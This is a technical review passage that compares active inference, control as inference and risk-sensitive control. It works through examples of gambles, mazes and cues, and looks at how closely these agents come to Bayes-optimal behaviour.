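The added factors are also unusual as priors because they depend on the agent's posterior, whereas a prior normally stays fixed while the posterior is computed. In the previous section's choice between a certain outcome and an even chance of two outcomes, the prior on plans expresses the agent's attraction to gambles by giving the certain outcome a weight of 1 and the gamble a weight of 2. This prior changes if the agent revises its beliefs about the gamble's outcomes.

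Nuijten and colleagues argue that normalising the priors only adds a constant, which cannot move the minimum. In this example, however, the normalising factor is 1 + 2 = 3, and it is constant only while the agent's beliefs about the outcomes of each plan stay fixed. Without normalisation, the weights on plans are all at least one, so they aren't probabilities, and F is no longer a bound on surprise under any fixed model.

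Finding the minimum thus becomes a fixed-point problem, in which the beliefs must minimise a free energy that they help to define. Nuijten and colleagues offer experimental evidence of convergence, which is fairly good but has some oddities. In the T-maze, the free energy appeared to settle after about 500 optimisation steps, but the probability of heading for the cue kept rising, from about 0.05 after ten steps to 0.41 after 1,500. In a larger grid world with a key and a locked door, the free energy increased during optimisation in two of four starting conditions. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the increase to the epistemic priors pushing the policy towards information. With a fixed model, a sustained increase would indicate that the optimiser had failed.

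Designers still benefit in practice because they can use general-purpose inference methods instead of special planning algorithms, and because the joint posterior contains a policy as well as a distribution over plans.

### A derivation from physics

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, try to derive expected free energy without first assuming that the agent minimises anything. Their argument builds on a 2022 handbook chapter by Barp and colleagues, *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents*. It starts from an agent and an environment that evolve together at random. Write h for what the agent has sensed and done so far, a for its future actions, and s and o for the paths of the environment and of the agent's observations. The result is

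−ln P(a | h) = E[ ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h) ],

with the expectation under P(s, o | a, h). Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s, o | a, h) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o | h) as its preferences. The right-hand side then has the form of an expected free energy, and the agent is more likely to take actions for which it is low.

The derivation requires a *precise agent*, meaning that the full path of the environment determines what the agent senses and does. Without this assumption, the product rule of probability leaves two more terms in the expectation, ln P(o | s, a, h) − ln P(a | s, o, h). For a precise agent both probabilities are one, so both logarithms are zero. Da Costa and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics, so a sufficiently detailed description of the environment would determine what they do. Their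 proof covers only countable sets of paths, although classical mechanics is normally continuous. They leave extending the proof to later work.

The assumption removes the two unwanted terms, but it also makes the ambiguity zero, because the environment's path determines the observations and their entropy given that path is therefore zero. Only the risk is left, KL(P(s | a, h) ‖ P(s | h)). Since the path also determines the actions, P(s | a, h) is P(s | h) restricted to the paths on which the agent does a, and divided by P(a | h) so that it sums to one. The log ratio of the two is −ln P(a | h) on every such path, so the risk is also −ln P(a | h), the surprise of the action. The theorem therefore equates the surprise of an action with itself, which is true however simple or complex the agent is.

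The "preferences" also don't have to be anything the agent wants, because P(s, o | h) is the average of the predictions over whatever the agent is going to do. A robot that always drives into the wall therefore prefers driving into the wall. Da Costa and colleagues see this generality as a strength because they can redescribe any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets the assumptions as active inference. But a description that fits every such algorithm gives a designer no reason to choose one score over another.

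In the algorithm, the designer specifies the preferences separately from the predictions, so the identity can fail. For example, if one action always leads to state A, another leads to A or B with equal probability, and the agent prefers both states equally, the risks are ln 2 and 0. The theorem would then give the actions probabilities of 0.5 and 1, which sum to more than 1. The usual softmax scales these to 1/3 and 2/3, but the theorem does not justify this scaling. The example violates the assumption because reaching A does not reveal which action the agent took. An agent with a noisy sensor also violates it, unless the description of the environment includes the cause of every sensor error. That description makes the agent precise, but leaves no ambiguity to minimise.

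### The dispute over the free energy principle

The reductio also depends on the free energy principle, and critics have found faults there. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, sets out the principle's argument. It begins with a system that moves partly at random and settles into a steady state, a long-run distribution over its possible conditions. One can rewrite the system's motion as descent on surprise plus a circulating flow that leaves the steady state unchanged. The argument then divides the system into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket* between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which the inside influences. Given the blanket, internal and external states are statistically independent. The argument then treats the internal states as encoding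 a belief about the external ones. With a Gaussian approximation, the internal states appear to descend a variational free energy.

Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai challenged several of these steps in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They showed that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and that rewriting the equations of motion requires previously unstated assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the original version of the result that links internal states to free energy. They argued that where the result does hold, the encoded belief equals the true conditional distribution, and that interpreting the result as Bayesian inference is insufficiently justified. They did not conclude that the general idea was worthless.

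Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied the same year in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They said the critique concerned an early formulation, and focused on the circulating flows between groups of states and on the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their reply defends the principle but also narrows it, because a result that requires restrictions on these flows no longer applies to everything with a boundary.

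In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, with Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, examined how narrow the remaining class is. They studied linear systems with noise, the simplest case available. The Markov blanket and the required restrictions on circulating flow held only for a small range of parameters, typically where perception and action were symmetric, which is unusual in living things. They also objected to a central step that replaces the average of a system's motion with the motion of its average state. The two are not generally the same, even in a linear system, because the system's present state depends on its history.

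A physical boundary need not be a statistical one. In a small example, an external variable drives a sensor and the sensor drives an internal variable, with no influence in the other direction. Each variable decays towards zero at unit rate, each link has unit strength, and all three variables receive independent noise of equal strength. The external and internal variables interact only through the sensor, yet in the steady state they have a correlation of about −0.04 given the sensor's current value. This is because the internal variable retains traces of earlier sensor values, which carry information about the external variable that the current value lacks. If each link worked equally strongly in both directions, and weakly enough for the system to stay stable, the correlation would be exactly zero.

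Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa responded to Aguilera and colleagues in 2022 by deriving the conditions under which sparse connections produce a Markov blanket when the steady state is Gaussian. They accept that missing connections alone don't guarantee one.

These critiques concern which physical systems behave as if they were making inferences. A robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and ranks plans by G does so because someone programmed it to, whether or not it has a Markov blanket. The critiques also don't affect the table of cue and wall, the match with LQG control or the agent's visits to the cue in the maze, since these follow from the formulas.

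The critiques weaken the reductio, because its opening premise is that every organism minimises free energy. Repairing that principle would not be enough to restore the conclusion. Millidge and colleagues consider it an open question which functional the principle requires, if any. They do not object to using expected free energy as an agent's objective, and they encourage researchers to try others.

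## Do these agents avoid risk or seek it?

Active inference agents minimise risk, defined as the KL divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes. An agent can sometimes lower this divergence by making its outcomes less predictable. Some of the literature calls these agents risk-averse because they minimise risk, but in control theory and economics, an agent is risk-averse if it gives up some of its average reward to make the reward more predictable.

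### Risk-sensitive control

Ordinary stochastic control minimises the expected total cost C. *Risk-sensitive control* instead minimises

J_θ = (1/θ) ln E[ e^(θC) ],

where the parameter θ sets the attitude to risk. van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, trace this criterion to work by Howard and Matheson on discrete states in 1972 and by Jacobson on continuous ones in 1973. For small θ it is approximately a mean plus a variance:

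J_θ ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) Var[C].

A positive θ penalises variability in cost, and a negative θ rewards it. As θ approaches zero, J_θ becomes the expected cost. For fixed behaviour with an uncertain cost, J_θ rises with θ, from the lowest possible cost as θ approaches −∞ to the highest as θ approaches +∞.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.89. If rewards count as negative costs, the gamble is worth 0.81 at θ = 0.1, 0.34 at θ = 1 and 1.91 at θ = −1. The mean-plus-variance formula also gives 0.81 at θ = 0.1, but at θ = 1 it gives slightly less than zero, which is worse than the gamble's worst outcome, so it is a poor approximation unless θ is small.

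Risk sensitivity also changes how hard a controller pushes. In the one-step problem from earlier sections, which starts at x = 2 and has quadratic costs and noise of variance 1, the action that minimises J_θ is

a = −2 / (2 − θ).

This is −1 for a risk-neutral controller, −1.33 for a risk-averse one with θ = 0.5, and −0.67 for a risk-seeking one with θ = −1. The risk-averse controller pushes harder because noise could otherwise carry the system far from zero. The agent of van de Laar and colleagues follows the same formula with θ = −β, so in this problem the controller they call "conservative" is exactly a risk-seeking one.

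At θ = 1 the expectation in J_θ becomes infinite, because the exponentiated cost grows as fast as the tail of the Gaussian shrinks. Van den Broek and colleagues find a similar breakdown in continuous time. With a quadratic final cost, the largest usable θ falls as the horizon lengthens. When costs are bounded, their agents stop acting at both extremes of θ, because an unlimited optimist relies entirely on luck and an unlimited pessimist expects the worst whatever it does.

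In another simulation, an agent started on the border between a target, which subtracted 10 from its cost, and a threat, which added 10. The simulation was run 1,000 times at each of four values of θ between −1 and 3. A larger θ raised the most common cost but made very high costs rarer.

### The duality with KL control

The optimal expected cost in KL control is −ln Z. At temperature 1, Z is the average of e^(−c) over passive trajectories, so the optimal cost is

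−ln E_p[ e^(−c) ].

This is also J_θ for the passive dynamics at θ = −1. The lowest total cost under control therefore equals the value a risk-seeking observer with that θ would assign to the uncontrolled system. In the earlier example with three next states, optimal control lowers the total cost from 1.30 to 0.97, which is also the value this observer would assign to the uncontrolled system.

The KL controller is not risk-seeking, because it minimises an ordinary expected cost that includes the price of steering. The risk-seeking observer treats good outcomes as more likely than they are, while the KL controller makes them more likely and pays for the change.Reversing the signs in the KL control problem gives the risk-averse version of the duality:

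ln E_p[ e^c ] = max over u of { E_u[c] − KL(u ‖ p) }.

A risk-averse controller behaves as though it faced an opponent who makes bad outcomes more likely but is penalised for doing so. This is why engineers use risk-averse control against disturbances they cannot model. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) applies this connection to real opponents, and computes a controller's response to a worst-case attack by averaging over simulated trajectories.

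*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends the duality to risk-sensitive controllers. It replaces the KL control cost with a related divergence that depends on θ. The optimal cost at θ then equals the value of the passive dynamics at θ − 1. In the three-state example, the optimal cost is 0.97 at θ = 0, 1.30 at θ = 1 and 1.55 at θ = 2. The cost-to-go equation stays linear after an exponential transformation, so the fast methods of KL control still work.

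They tested this on a point mass that moved over two hills and incurred a lower cost near the tops. One hill was slightly lower but less steep, so a disturbance was less likely to knock the mass off it. The controller with θ = 0.1 stayed mainly on the lower hill, and the one with θ = −0.1 stayed mainly on the higher hill. The risk-neutral controller divided its time almost equally between the two.

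In path integral control, the shift in θ is 1/λ, where λ is the temperature. Van den Broek and colleagues show that the sampling formula for the risk-neutral case still works if λ is replaced with λ / (1 − λθ), under the same conditions as before and provided that the average does not diverge. At θ = 1/λ, the optimal cost is the expected cost of the uncontrolled system.

### One gamble under four objectives

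The choice between a sure reward of 1 and the gamble shows clearly how the objectives differ. In the table below, the inverse temperature is 1 and the agent has no prior preference for either action. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. The sure reward has a value of 1 in every row.

| Objective | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
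|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | ln E[e^r] = 1.91 | 0.71 |
| Risk term of active inference | E[r] + entropy = 1.51 | 0.625 |
| Conditioning on success with fixed dynamics | E[r] = 0.90 | 0.475 |
| Risk-averse exponential criterion, θ = 1 | −ln E[e^(−r)] = 0.34 | 0.34 |

The agent with fixed dynamics is risk-neutral. It still gambles nearly half the time, because the two options have similar values and it chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The two agents above it in the table favour the gamble, for different reasons, even though the gamble has a lower average reward.

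### Why conditioning on success is over-optimistic

An agent that conditions on success assumes that things went well and infers which actions it probably took. If it gambled, this assumption raises its probability of having won from the true value of 0.3 to 0.90.

Over several steps, the same mistake enters through the value of the next state. Levine shows that exact inference leads to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[ e^(V(s′)) ],

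in which one excellent outcome can outweigh any number of terrible ones. A lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses 100 has an average reward of −99.9. The formula values it at 3.1, so the agent prefers it to a sure reward of 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. Raising the loss from 100 to a million would not change this, because e^(−100) is already negligible.

The formula is correct for a KL controller, which can make a winning ticket more likely by accepting a KL penalty. An agent that can only decide whether to buy the ticket would make disastrous choices if it used the same formula.

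Levine's remedy holds the transition probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy vary. The agent then uses the ordinary average of the next state's value, so the lottery is worth −99.9 and the agent almost never chooses it. Millidge and colleagues also hold the dynamics fixed in their version of control as inference. The planning correction alone does not have this effect.

Fixing the dynamics makes the agent risk-neutral, so it weighs a small chance of disaster only by its contribution to the average cost. A designer who wants the agent to avoid such risks more strongly has to add risk aversion separately.

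### The entropy bonus in active inference

The active inference agent does not share this optimism, because it predicts outcomes with its model's true probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues define its score in a fully observed MDP as the risk alone. With preferences C(s) ∝ e^(βr(s)), the agent therefore maximises β E[r] plus the entropy bonus, which is 0.61 for the gamble and zero for the sure reward.

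This is a preference for unpredictable states, even if their rewards are predictable. If the sure reward of 1 comes in either of two rooms with equal probability, its variance is still zero, but its entropy bonus is now 0.69, so the agent prefers it to the gamble. If all the original rewards are instead a tenth as large, the variance of the gamble falls to a hundredth of what it was, but its bonus is still 0.61. Active inference then values the gamble at 0.70, which is more than its best possible outcome of 0.3, whereas the risk-sensitive criterion can't value a gamble above its best outcome for any θ.

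The bonus also cannot exceed ln K when there are K possible states, and it is only 0.008 for the lottery with a 99.9% chance of losing 100. An active inference agent will therefore gamble when the averages are close, but it won't accept a much worse average for a small chance of winning.

Raising the inverse temperature β makes the entropy bonus matter less and brings the agent closer to risk-neutral. The sure reward is better by 0.1 on average, which adds 0.1β in its favour and outweighs the entropy bonus once β exceeds about 6.1. The agent gambles 40% of the time at β = 10 and 20% of the time at β = 20. If an agent instead conditions on success, a designer who raises β to get more decisive behaviour also makes it more reckless. In units of reward, this agent values the gamble at 1.91 when β = 1 and at 2.88 when β = 10, approaching the top prize of 3.

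### Is active inference risk-averse?

Da Costa and colleagues argue in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that these agents avoid risk. The agents minimise the KL divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions over outcomes, which steers them away from outcomes that have low probability under their preferences. The paper recommends this property for applications where mistakes could be catastrophic, such as robot-assisted surgery.

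The risk term penalises disfavoured outcomes through the expected log preference. Log preferences are rewards up to a constant, so an agent that maximises expected reward avoids the same outcomes just as strongly. Apart from expected reward, the risk term contains only the entropy, which the agent is rewarded for increasing.

Their evidence comes from a T-shaped maze in which one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other loses $1,000 per step. The agent has two moves and can visit a cue that shows which arm is which. If it visits the cue first, it is certain to collect $1,000. If it enters an arm first, it is equally likely to end with $2,000 or nothing. They report that the active inference agent goes to the cue, whereas an agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the arms. They conclude that only active inference is both sensitive to information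 and risk-averse.

The paper's own score does not produce this difference. The log preferences are 1,000 for the rewarding arm, −1,000 for the losing arm and 0 elsewhere. (The paper prints them with the signs reversed.) On the first move, the expected log preference is zero whether the agent goes to the cue or to an arm. The agent does not know which arm holds the reward, so the entropy of the predicted state is ln 2 in both cases. In the maze as the paper describes it, the state determines the observation, so there is no ambiguity. The cue and the arms therefore score the same, and they still do when the score covers both moves, whether or not the agent can respond to what it learns.

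Moving the preferences to observations does not make the agent risk-averse by their classification, because expected free energy is then exactly minus the sum of expected log preference and information gain.

Da Costa and colleagues point out that the other agents would also visit the cue if the loss were set at $1,001. They object that this tuning is arbitrary because there is no way to choose between $1,001 and, say, $1,005, but their own agent needs the same adjustment to break its tie.

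Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "risk". In their synthesis of the discrete theory, Da Costa and colleagues write that the risk term leads to "risk sensitive policies" in economics. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes policies that minimise expected complexity as risk-averse. Nuijten and colleagues define risk as the divergence from a target state. Under that definition, every agent that minimises this divergence avoids risk, whatever its attitude to variance.

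The term does discourage spread in some cases. Suppose an agent prefers a Gaussian distribution of positions with variance 1, and its predicted mean already matches the preferred one. If the predicted variance is 4, the risk is 0.81, and the agent tries to become more predictable because the risk would be zero at a variance of 1. But if the predicted variance is 0.25, the risk is 0.32, and the agent would rather be less predictable. It tries to match the preferred variance, which the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

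A designer can make the agent more cautious by having log preferences rise more slowly at high rewards than at low ones. For example, ln C could be β(1 − e^(−r)) plus a constant. This term alone ranks the two options in the same order as the risk-averse criterion at θ = 1, but the entropy bonus still makes the agent prefer the gamble unless β exceeds about 1.8.

### One family for all attitudes to risk

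The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the *Rényi divergences*. The Rényi divergence of order ρ is

D_ρ(P ‖ Q) = 1/(ρ − 1) × ln Σ P^ρ Q^(1−ρ),

and it approaches the KL divergence as ρ approaches 1. Higher orders penalise P more heavily for putting probability where Q has very little.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, use this family to connect over-optimism, risk neutrality and risk aversion. They start from the trajectory distribution of an agent that has conditioned on success, and look for the policy whose own trajectory distribution is closest to it. The policy can change only the actions, so the transition probabilities are the same in both distributions and cancel in their ratio. What remains at each step is π(a | s) / e^(−c(s, a)). With order ρ = 1 + θ, the divergence becomes

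(1/θ) ln E[ exp( θ Σ { c(s, a) + ln π(a | s) } ) ] + constant.

This is risk-sensitive control of the cost plus the log probability of the actions. The optimal policy is proportional to e^(−Q), with

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + (1/θ) ln E[ e^(θV(s′)) ],

V(s) = −ln Σ e^(−Q(s, a)).

Q and V are costs here, so lower is better. Setting θ = 0 gives the policy with fixed dynamics. As θ approaches −1, the policy approaches the exact posterior, so conditioning on success is risk-seeking in the technical sense. Three rows of the gamble table therefore lie on one scale set by θ, which does not include the active inference agent. The probability of gambling is 0.71 at θ = −1, 0.475 at θ = 0 and 0.34 at θ = 1.

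If actions have deterministic outcomes, the same policy is optimal at every θ, even though the policy itself is random. This is because the agent can reproduce the target distribution exactly, and every Rényi divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. The order of the divergence matters only when the agent cannot reproduce the target. In the gamble, the target includes a 90% chance of winning, which no choice of action can achieve, so θ determines how the agent compromises.

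Ito and Kashima also built a learning algorithm from this result and tested it on a simulated pendulum. During training, the controllers performed about equally well at all the values of θ tested. Ito and Kashima then lengthened the pendulum by up to half without retraining the controllers. The costs of the risk-averse controller (θ = 0.02) hardly changed, whereas those of the risk-neutral controller formed a second, higher cluster. This fits the idea that risk aversion protects against errors in the model, but they tested only one selected controller for each θ. Learning failed when θ was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable.

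### Continuous time and the matching conditions

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, prove the corresponding result for systems with Brownian noise. As in path integral control, noise and control have to enter through the same channels. In one dimension, let the noise have variance σ² per unit of time and let an action a cost ½Ra². The target distribution is the passive one times e^(−state cost/λ). Minimising the Rényi divergence from this target is equivalent to risk-sensitive control if

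ρ = 1 + λθ and R = λ / (ρσ²).

The risk-sensitive action is ρ times the action that minimises the divergence, so the solution also needs converting. The two actions differ because the log ratio of the two trajectory distributions varies with the noise, and the exponential criterion responds to this variation as well as to variation in the state cost.

An engineer usually knows R, σ² and the desired θ, and has to solve for the temperature. The conditions give

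λ = Rσ² / (1 − Rσ²θ),

which is the replacement temperature that van den Broek and colleagues found. With R = σ = 1 and θ = 0.5, both λ and ρ are 2, so the engineer has to double the action that minimises the divergence. The temperature is positive only if θ is below 1/(Rσ²). For a given system, the equivalence therefore covers every degree of risk seeking but only a limited range of risk aversion, although Kataoka and colleagues present it as a framework for "arbitrary risk attitudes".

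They explain that a high order of the divergence keeps the controller away from trajectories that are improbable under the target, while a low order allows them. This explanation applies when the controller cannot reach the target, for example because it comes from a restricted family. An unrestricted controller in continuous time can normally reproduce the target exactly, so the order does not affect which controller minimises the divergence. Attitude to risk enters only through the conversion of the action and its cost. Their proof also assumes an integrability condition that, taken literally, excludes ordinary linear feedback in a system with Gaussian noise, even though the conversion gives the right answer there.

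The papers use different symbols and conventions for the same attitudes to risk. The last column below gives the order of the divergence when the controlled distribution is its first argument.

| Source | Risk parameter in the paper | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Order of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Broek and colleagues | θ | 0 | Above 0 | Not used |
| Dvijotham and Todorov | α | 0 | Above 0 | 1 − α |
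| Ito and Kashima | η | 0 | Above 0 | 1 + η |
| Kataoka and colleagues | θ = (α − 1)/λ | 0 | Above 0 | α |

An order of 0.5 corresponds to a risk-averse controller in Dvijotham and Todorov's framework but a risk-seeking one in the two later papers. The relation between order and risk is reversed partly because Dvijotham and Todorov use the divergence only as a penalty on control, whereas the later papers use it as the whole objective. Dvijotham and Todorov also make the passive distribution the first argument of the divergence and scale the divergence differently.

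## How close do they come to optimal behaviour, and what does seeking information add?

A policy is *Bellman optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected reward from any state at any time. When the horizon is finite and the transition probabilities are known, *backward induction* finds such a policy. It works out the best action for every state at the last step, then uses those choices to work out the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the present. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent would choose the same actions.

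### Planning for one step and for several

If the agent's preferences are built from rewards, then as the inverse temperature β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy in an MDP is also the plan with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent takes the one whose future states are hardest to predict. The limit applies to the agent's choice. A designer can't give the agent the limiting preference prior itself, because that prior assigns zero probability to every state except the best ones. Any plan that passes through another state would have infinite expected free energy, and often this is true of every plan.

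The best plan can still be worse than the best policy. The standard scheme adds up the probabilities of all plans that start with the same action, then takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this is Bellman optimal when the agent looks one step ahead. They give no such guarantee for longer horizons, because the totals include plans that the agent would abandon once it saw where its first action had led.

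Suppose a robot has two moves, can always see where it is, and collects its reward at the end. Its first move can be to a slow charger worth 0.6, where the second move makes no difference, or into a lift that stops at floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. The dock, worth 1, is to the east on floor 1 and to the west on floor 2, and going the wrong way earns nothing. Backward induction starts with the second move. The robot can reach the dock for certain from either floor, so the lift is worth 1 and the robot should take it.

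A fixed plan specifies the second move in advance. "Lift, then east" and "lift, then west" each reach the dock half the time, so each is worth 0.5, while the two plans that start with the charger are each worth 0.6. For large β the standard agent therefore goes to the charger, and replanning doesn't help because the robot never gets into the lift. The agent does better with a smaller β. If it scores whole trajectories, as in the theorem, the lift plans get an entropy bonus of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which outweighs the difference in reward when β is below 6.9. The robot then takes the lift because the lift's destination is unpredictable, replans when it arrives, and reaches the dock.

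The remedy is to define the score recursively. *Sophisticated inference*, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores an action by its immediate expected free energy plus that of the best action in whatever state follows:

G(a | s) = KL(p(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) min over a′ of G(a′ | s′).

This is the Bellman equation with risk in place of cost. In the example, the lift scores 0.4β + 0.69 lower than the charger, so the agent takes the lift at every β. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β goes to infinity, the recursive scheme coincides with backward induction over any finite horizon. At a finite β, the entropy bonus remains, so the agent can still prefer the gamble from the previous section.

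If every action has one certain outcome, the standard scheme is also optimal in the limit of large β, because fixing a plan in advance then loses nothing and the best plan dominates the total. At a finite β, it can still choose a worse action. Suppose that one first action can lead to a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the second action, and another leads to 0.8 either way. At β = 1 the two totals are e + 1 = 3.72 and 2e^0.8 = 4.45, so the agent chooses the action that leads to 0.8. The better first action has the larger total only when β is above about 3.3.

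The results carry over to POMDPs if the agent's inference is exact. The original implementation of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate beliefs, so its performance depends on how good the approximation is. Da Costa and colleagues nevertheless expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most tasks that involve collecting reward.

In their paper on epistemic priors, Nuijten and colleagues tested the difference in a maze built to require reactions. The agent moves among five locations, and a parameter controls how often its moves succeed. A failed move puts it permanently in a safe sink. One of two locations is the correct goal, and a cue shows which, but an agent that visits the cue returns to a random location. With the parameter at its maximum, finishing at the correct goal scores 1, at a wrong location −1, and in the sink 0.33. Each agent played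 200 episodes.

| Agent | Visits the cue | Reaches the correct goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Standard expected free energy | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Reward planning (with the planning correction) | 0% | 17% | 0.18 |
| Marginal inference | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

The first agent earned the most any agent could. The standard agent has the lift problem, because a fixed plan can't specify the right move from a location that will be chosen at random. The reward planner earned less than the 0.33 it could have earned with certainty. Its remaining optimism may explain this, since an agent that maximises exponentiated reward at β = 1 values an equal chance of 1 or −1 the same as a certain reward of 0.43.

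The reward planner's failure to visit the cue is harder to attribute to reward maximisation itself, because an agent gets the most reward in this maze by visiting the cue. The planner's policy depends on its location but not on what the cue showed, so it assigns no value to a visit.

### What information is worth to an optimal agent

An agent that plans with its future beliefs needs no separate reason to look at a cue. With beliefs as its states, a POMDP has a Bellman equation of its own:

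V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′) }.

Here γ is the discount factor and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. A policy that always takes the maximising action is *Bayes-optimal*. Information has value in this equation, even without a term of its own, because the agent chooses its next action after the observation, from a better belief.

Suppose the agent wins a prize of 1 for guessing the hidden value correctly, and the earlier cue is right 90% of the time. If the agent assigns probability b to the first of the two settings, its best guess has an expected value equal to the larger of b and 1 − b. This is 0.5 before the cue and 0.9 after either reading. In general, V is a convex function of the belief, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The possible beliefs after an observation, weighted by their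 probabilities, average to the current belief, so the expected value after observing is never lower than the value before.

An agent's best guess can be the same with or without a cue, even when the fact the cue reports on matters to the agent. Suppose the agent is already 95% sure of the first setting. A reading that points to the second lowers this to 68%, so the agent still guesses the first. Because the cue can't change the guess, the Bayes-optimal agent won't give up any reward for it. The information gain is still 0.08 nats, and at β = 0.1 an active inference agent would give up 0.8 units of reward for it, which is most of the prize.

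If no later choice depends on the hidden value, the Bayes-optimal agent gives up no reward to see the cue, but the active inference agent still does, as before. The total reward lost over time depends on whether the uncertainty runs out. Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference agents explore until they have resolved enough uncertainty for reward to take over, which is right if the hidden value is fixed. But if someone tosses a new coin in a closed box at every step and the agent can look inside, each look gains 0.69 nats, however many times the agent has looked before. It will therefore give up to 0.69/β units of reward per step for as long as it runs.

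An agent can have the ability to react without the information bonus, and vice versa. In the table below, the agent first either reads the 90% cue or collects a reward of 0.2. It then guesses the hidden value for a prize of 1, without finding out whether the guess was right. In the last two columns, it has nothing to guess. The inverse temperature is 1, so a nat counts as much as a unit of reward.

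| Agent | Cue, then guess | 0.2, then guess | Cue, no guess | 0.2, no guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans, reward only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fixed plans, reward plus information | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Policies, reward only (Bayes-optimal) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Policies, reward plus information | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The agent should read the cue when there is a guess to make and collect the 0.2 when there isn't. Only the Bayes-optimal agent does both here. The agent with fixed plans and no bonus never reads the cue. With the bonus, it reads the cue in both cases when β is below 1.84 and in neither when β is above 1.84, so tuning β doesn't help. The fourth agent, which corresponds to sophisticated inference, reads a useful cue at every β and ignores a useless one once β exceeds 1.84, but the bonus is never the reason it chooses correctly.

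Some comparisons in the literature credit active inference with an advantage that comes from planning with policies. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines a published claim that an agent maximising expected utility is indifferent to the cue in a T-maze whose arms it cannot leave. If the correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1, entering an arm without checking the cue is worth 0 on average. Going to the cue first and then to the arm it indicates is worth 1. An agent that maximises only reward therefore goes to the cue, provided it can plan to use what it sees there. The indifferent agent belongs in the first row of the table.

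Da Costa and colleagues also question whether reward is the right standard. They cite experiments in which people explore in a directed way and keep their options open, and conclude that people are not pure reward maximisers. But, as they acknowledge, exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so a Bayes-optimal agent would do much of this too. Stronger evidence against pure reward maximisation comes from cases where people give up reward for information they know they can't use.

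### A bound on what the agent loses

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, derives a bound on *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. If the information bonus compensates for planning with fixed plans, this bound helps assess how well it does so.

Wei first writes the standard active inference agent as an MDP over beliefs, so that it can be compared directly with the Bayes-optimal agent. The active inference agent differs in that its reward includes the information gain and its planning is *open-loop*, meaning that its planned beliefs follow the transition probabilities but ignore the observations that will arrive on the way. A third agent, included for comparison, also plans open-loop but gets no reward for information gain. All three agents, shown in the first three rows of the table above, update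 their beliefs on real observations once they act, so only their planning differs.

The *value of information*, in a definition Wei adapts from Ronald Howard's work of 1966, is the difference between what an agent can expect if it will see the next observation before choosing and what it can expect if it won't. Wei shows that planning with observations improves the expected value of the next belief by at most

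R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2 × information gain),

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. Observations that carry little information can't be worth much, which gives the bonus some justification. The reverse doesn't hold. For the single guess, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out, the limit is 0.86 and the cue is actually worth 0.4. For the agent that was already 95% sure, the limit is 0.40 and the cue is worth nothing.

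The main theorem bounds the regret of the two open-loop agents:

without the bonus: ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²,

with the bonus: the same, minus (C + 1) I / (1 − γ).

I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. ε measures how suboptimal the optimal agent's actions appear under the open-loop agent's own evaluation. C limits how much more often the open-loop agent reaches any situation than the optimal agent does. Wei concludes that choosing actions by expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, and that the information-gain bonus closes part of the gap between the open-loop and optimal policies.

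The bonus removes a fraction (1 − γ) / (γ R_max) of the information term. This fraction is small when the agent looks far ahead. With R_max = 1, it is 5% for γ = 0.95 and 1% for γ = 0.99. It also shrinks as the rewards get larger. But the theorem assumes that rewards are large enough to keep the agent from being distracted by information, and Wei's practical advice for meeting that condition is to make the differences in reward large.

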